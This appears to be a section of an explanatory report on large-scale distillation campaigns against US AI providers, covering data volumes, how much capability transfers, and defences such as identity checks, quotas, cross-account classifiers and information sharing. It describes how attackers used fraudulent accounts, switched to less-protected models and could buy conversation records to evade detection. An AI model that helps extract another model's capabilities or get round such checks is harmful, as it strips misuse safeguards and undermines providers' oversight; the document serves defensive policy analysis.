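China's government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back Chinese AI, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026),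 a Reuters investigation.

Critics also point out that US developers trained their own models on other people's work. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence. This weakens the companies' moral case, but it doesn't make the distillation claims less likely to be true.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Outsiders can't easily check the account records behind its figures. Large-scale distillation still seems very likely to have taken place, since OpenAI and three US agencies have also reported it. The exact counts and the role of each company are less certain.

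### How much data the answers take up

Anthropic doesn't publish the length of the collected answers or the size of its models. Suppose that an average answer has 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, and that the weights take up one terabyte:

| Collected answers | Estimated size | Compared with the weights | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 0.6 gigabytes | 0.06% | 8 minutes |
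| All three companies, February report | 64 gigabytes | 6.4% | 14 hours |
| Alibaba, May to July | 604 gigabytes | 60% | 5.6 days |

The February campaigns therefore probably needed far less data than a copy of the weights. This isn't clear for Alibaba's campaign, since answers with detailed reasoning could easily be several times longer than assumed here, which might bring the total above the size of the weights. However, a cap on outbound data would not have stopped any of these campaigns, because a service with many customers has to let all their answers out, and the collected answers were part of that traffic.

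A copy of the hospitals' detector would take even less. A user who already has 100,000 scans needs only one probability for each. At four bytes per probability, the answers total 400 kilobytes, or about 0.3% of the detector's size.

### How much ability is transferred

There is much less public evidence on how much the student models learned. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in February. But the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

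Anthropic has since run distillation experiments. It found that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A distilled model could also help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking, even when the training answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no scores for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unclear. It adds that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the distilled model.

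Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. It concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The US agencies, by contrast, call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

These findings are compatible, because a company may depend heavily on a rival's answers to refine its model and still need its own chips and engineers to build that model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would affect updates to existing models first, because those updates rely more on later-stage training. Limits on computing power would do more to delay entirely new models.

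### Defences, and who pays for them

Anthropic now requires some users to verify their identity if it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security researchers, because people often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies must therefore supply more evidence before they can start work.

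Checks can also make customers trust a provider less. Hale (2026) reports in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that Claude Code, a programming tool, had been tracking whether people were using it from China. Even customers with nothing to hide may object to a tool that monitors their location.

A quota works only if it is set above honest use and below dishonest use. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which many ordinary users would exceed. Alibaba's campaign was more conspicuous, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. A daily limit of 200 would have cut that sharply, but it would also have blocked the average user of Argonne's gateway, who sent about 375 requests a day.

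Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. Anthropic uses automated classifiers for this and tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation so it can act against them together. Such systems inevitably make mistakes. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

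Monitoring also conflicts with confidentiality. The operator of an encrypted service such as Cohere's Model Vault could look only for unusual timing or volume. Hospitals that want privacy from their provider have to accept that the provider will also see less of what a dishonest customer does.

Another option is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic also stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages before the model's reasoning in a conversation. Honest developers lose some flexibility, and people who want to check how the model reached an answer have less information.

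NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would be dangerous in medicine, because a doctor wrongly flagged as a distiller could receive a misleading probability for a real patient without warning. The hospitals should instead refuse suspicious requests openly.

Providers that share warnings can detect a campaign spread across several of them. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts. Anthropic thinks US competition law makes this harder than it should be and has asked Congress to help. Sharing also makes a mistake more harmful, because a customer wrongly suspected by one company might lose access to the others' models too.

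These measures show some signs of working. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival's model that it considered less well protected. Anthropic also saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. In late November, unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the crackdown and the new chip restrictions were both threatening Chinese developers' progress.

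Sanctions have played little part so far. The US Treasury Secretary threatened them in July, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

The biggest gap is that companies can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Those people may have had genuine accounts and used them normally, so checks on identity and volume would find nothing wrong.

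The hospitals would find most of these defences easier to apply than Anthropic does. They know every user, so they could limit how many scans each person submits in total and compare that person's submissions with the number of patients they treat. Their agreement would still need to forbid partners from passing on stored answers. Otherwise, a clinic that had legitimately collected 100,000 results could give them, along with the scans, to a company that never sent a query.
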